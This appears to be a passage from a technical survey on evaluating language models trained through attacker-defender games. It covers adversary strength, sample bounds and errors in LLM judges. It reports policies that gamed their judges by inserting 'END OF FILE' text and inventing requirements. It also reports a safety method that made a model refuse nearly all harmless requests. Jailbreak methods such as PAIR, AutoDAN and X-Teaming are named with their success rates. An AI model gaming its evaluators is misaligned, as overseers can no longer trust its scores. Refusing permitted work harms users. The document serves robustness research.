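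$$J(\hat\pi,\tilde q) - W(\hat\pi) = \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q\,\|\,q_{\hat\pi}) \;\ge\; 0.$$

In the earlier example with two groups of users and $\tau' = 0.3$, the measured value would be 0.76 if the adversary's weights stayed at their reference values, while the true worst-case value is 0.69.

The overestimate can differ between models, so a weak adversary can also rank them wrongly. Suppose two kinds of attack succeed at these rates:

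| Attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 10% | 15% |
| Encoded text | 60% | 20% |

An attacker that has learned only role play makes A look safer, although A's worst case is three times as bad. A developer who uses such an attacker to choose between training methods will favour methods that leave other weaknesses unfixed.

In tests by Paulus and colleagues, AdvGame's apparent advantage over Self-RedTeam similarly depended on the attacker. AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts at each request, succeeded on 11% of requests against the Qwen model trained with AdvGame and on 41% against Self-RedTeam's model. The automated attack that doesn't need readable text succeeded about equally often against both.

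Game researchers faced this problem earlier. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed freezing a finished agent and training a new opponent to exploit it. In small games, the resulting estimate of exploitability converged to the true value, and in large ones the new opponent learned to exploit even an AlphaZero agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to Solly, a Liar's Poker agent. Once Solly is frozen, its opponent faces an ordinary learning problem, so a small network is enough. Against later versions of Solly, the opponent's winnings in a three-player game fell to about 0.25 units a round. The paper treats this as a lower bound on Solly's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

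Training several opponents and reporting the most successful one tightens the bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for very large groups of agents, uses three learning methods. The two weaker methods recovered at least 94% of the strongest one's gain, and further training changed the results by less than 1%. This agreement suggests that none of them simply got stuck. But all three could still miss the same weakness, so although a trained opponent can prove that a policy is exploitable, it can't prove that the policy isn't.

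Some adversaries need no training. If the adversary chooses among ten groups of users, for example, the developer can measure all ten and take the lowest result. This estimate is biased in the opposite direction, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually too low. If all ten groups have a true success rate of 80% and each is tested on 50 prompts, the lowest measured rate will be about 71%. Choosing the worst group on half the prompts and measuring it on the other half removes this bias.

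### Learning the game from finite data

Even an exact solver would solve the wrong game if the payoffs were estimated from too few comparisons. The number of comparisons needed depends on coverage, which measures how well the data determine the payoffs that matter. Suppose the equilibrium policy almost always gives response A. To learn that neither B nor C beats A, the developer needs comparisons of A with each of them, but hardly any of B with C. Theorists call this requirement unilateral coverage because only one player departs from the equilibrium at a time.

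The coverage constant $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ measures how many times larger the squared payoff error can be on these pairs than on the recorded comparisons. If the payoffs of different pairs are unrelated and A against C makes up 1% of the data, the constant is at least 100. For a language model, most pairs of responses never appear in the data, so the constant is finite only if the payoff follows a pattern that the model can learn from other pairs. If the payoff is linear in $d$ known features, for instance, well-chosen data can bring the constant down to about $d$.

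Ye and colleagues combined a KL penalty with explicit pessimism and obtained an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ from $n$ comparisons. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, drop the pessimism. They fit the payoff by least squares, solve the regularised game as if the estimate were correct, and prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi_1,\hat\pi_2) \;\le\; O\!\left(\Big(\frac1\tau+\frac1{\tau^3}\Big)\,\frac{C_{\mathrm{uni}}\,\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

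Here $\mathcal G$ is the set of candidate payoff functions, which must be finite and contain the true one. A hundred times as much data now reduces the bound a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

The faster rate comes from the shape of the regularised game. If the payoff errors on the relevant pairs are at most $e$, the absolute changes in the two equilibrium policies' probabilities sum to at most $2e/\tau$. Each player's objective is almost flat near an equilibrium, so the loss from a small move is proportional to the square of the move. The gap is therefore proportional to $e^2$, which shrinks like $1/n$ under least squares. Unilateral coverage is enough because errors on pairs where both players depart from the equilibrium cancel in the proof, since whatever they add to one player's payoff they take from the other's.

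Because of the factor $1/\tau^3$, the new bound helps only once the error is small. With the constants in the proof, the gap is at most $2(2/\tau+10/\tau^3)\,e^2$. A cruder argument gives $2e$ for any $\tau$, if the error is at most $e$ on every pair. The new bound is smaller only when $e$ is below 0.08 at $\tau = 1$, and below 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.1$. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes on the order of 100 million comparisons, even with good coverage and few candidate payoff functions.

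Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for the last policy of a self-play run, which adds an optimisation error of at most $24/(\tau\sqrt{T+1})$ after $T$ exact updates. At $\tau = 0.1$, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 6 million updates.

The penalty replaces pessimism only where the data provide coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives response C 1% of the time, the data contain no comparisons involving C, and the fitted payoff wrongly predicts that C always wins while all other responses tie. The regularised equilibrium then multiplies C's odds by $e^{1/(2\tau)}$, so the policy gives C 1.6% of the time at $\tau = 1$, 60% at $\tau = 0.1$ and over 99% at $\tau = 0.05$. At the weights that developers commonly use, the penalty alone would not contain this error, so explicit pessimism is still useful when coverage is in doubt.

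Coverage is also hard to check because it is defined around the equilibrium that the developer is trying to find. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead defines it around the reference policy, which is known. The data must then cover cases in which one player departs from the reference while the others follow it. The paper obtains the $1/n$ rate for games with $m$ players whose aims need not be opposed, including attacker-defender games like AdvGame. However, the error bound includes a factor of $e^{m/\tau}$, which is about 485 million for two players at $\tau = 0.1$. The result also assumes that an exact equilibrium can be computed. The paper's practical algorithm finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players may coordinate, and its error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

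Conversations and tool use involve many steps, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the $1/n$ rate to games with $H$ steps. Their theorem has a condition that, multiplied out, reads

$$\frac1\tau + \log\frac1\alpha \;\le\; \frac{1}{4H^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any action. If the reference ever has two possible actions, $\alpha$ is at most 1/2 and the left side exceeds 0.69, while the right side is never more than 0.25. The condition therefore holds only for a reference policy that never varies its action, and the KL penalty would forbid any departure from that policy. The theorem as stated doesn't establish the fast rate for multi-step games that leave the players any choice. The single-step theorem has no such condition.

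### Errors in the judge

More data cannot correct a judge that is consistently wrong. If the judge overrates the policy's responses by some amount on average, the true payoff is lower than the guaranteed one by the same amount.

An adversary that shifts training toward rare prompts exposes the policy's weaknesses, but it can also make the judge less reliable by moving the game away from the judge's training data. In the earlier bound from Tang and colleagues, the multiplier on the judge's training error is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for responses. If an adversary raises one type of prompt from 10% of the data to 50%, the factor for prompts is 1.67. If the factor for responses is 2, a judge with a training error of 0.1 could then overrate the policy by up to 0.33.

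The payoff during training may not show that the judge is flawed. In self-play between rival policies, the game's value is 1/2 however bad the judge is. If the judge always prefers answers that end with a certain phrase, both players learn to add the phrase, and the win rate returns to 50%. In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues found that when the judge scored responses one at a time, validation rewards looked better even though the defender was less robust.

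A second judge may make the same mistakes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict scored well on Arena-Hard-V2 by writing answers that misled the benchmark's judge. Some answers contained text such as "END OF FILE", apparently to make the judge treat the material it was assessing as finished. Others invented extra requirements that only the policy's own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real instructions. This happened whether the training judge scored single answers or compared pairs, so the pairwise comparisons used in Nash learning don't prevent it.

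*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language-model judges with 15 attacks and 8 defences, and found that how easily the judges were fooled varied greatly with the wording of their instructions and the choice of model. In one example, a tiny change to a text raised its score from 9.3 to 10.

### Testing a robustness claim

A sound test starts by freezing the policy and training new adversaries against it. The adversary from the original run is a poor substitute because it trained against earlier versions of the policy, and the policy has learned to resist it. The new adversaries should use several methods, including some that the game did not allow, and should train until more computation no longer improves them.

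The developer should fix the adversary's budget in advance, because a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can make the same model look robust or fragile. The budget includes how far the adversary may move from its reference, whether it can see the policy's weights, how much computation it has, and how many attempts it gets. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred.

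In one of the more thorough tests of a game-trained model, Liu, Jiang and colleagues attacked the finished Qwen2.5 defenders with three existing methods that adapt to the model's answers. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

| Attack | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewrites a single prompt repeatedly) | 30% → 15% | 31% → 19% | 22% → 11% |
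| AutoDAN (searches for a prompt by optimisation) | 52% → 45% | 56% → 34% | 17% → 11% |
| X-Teaming (plans a conversation over several turns) | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

Every rate fell, so the defender learned more than how to beat its own attacker. But the attacker in training wrote single prompts, and attacks spread over several turns still succeeded most of the time. AdvGame's Llama model shows a similar limit. Attack success fell from 59% to 6% on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the training requests, but only from 49% to 42% on the DAN jailbreaks. None of these tests used a new attacker trained from scratch against the finished defender, which would be the closest equivalent of the poker experiment.

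The judge in the test should differ from the one in training, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. That sample has to come from the trained policy's responses, since the policy may have learned to trigger judge errors that are rare elsewhere. False alarms can also inflate the measured attack success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, an attacker with ten attempts per request will appear to succeed on about 18% of requests even if no attack works.

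Both research groups ran some tests with judges they had not used in training. Paulus and colleagues used a Qwen or Llama model as the judge in training and GPT-4o in most of their safety tests. Self-RedTeam used GPT-4o and a HarmBench classifier to judge its adaptive attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also trained a second model with a different safety classifier and scored it with the original classifier. It did better than the original model on 8 of 11 measures, which is evidence against simple overfitting to one judge. The classifiers could still all share errors, which only human checks could detect.

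The number of test prompts limits how precisely any judge can estimate a model's average score. A bound from Tang and colleagues implies that, for scores between 0 and 1, an average over 100 prompts can be off by up to 0.14 at 95% confidence, and an average over 1,000 by up to 0.04. Sampling more responses to the same prompts doesn't reduce this error.

Finally, the test should report how much worse the robust model performs in ordinary use than a model given the same training without an adversary. In tests by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, another safety method, LLM-LAT, made a Llama model refuse almost every harmful request, but the model's compliance with harmless requests on one test fell from 92% to 0.4%. Self-RedTeam shows a milder trade-off. Without the extra training on example answers, attacks on its 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 27% of the time on WildJailbreak instead of 37%,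 but its win rate on general instructions was 21% instead of 38%.
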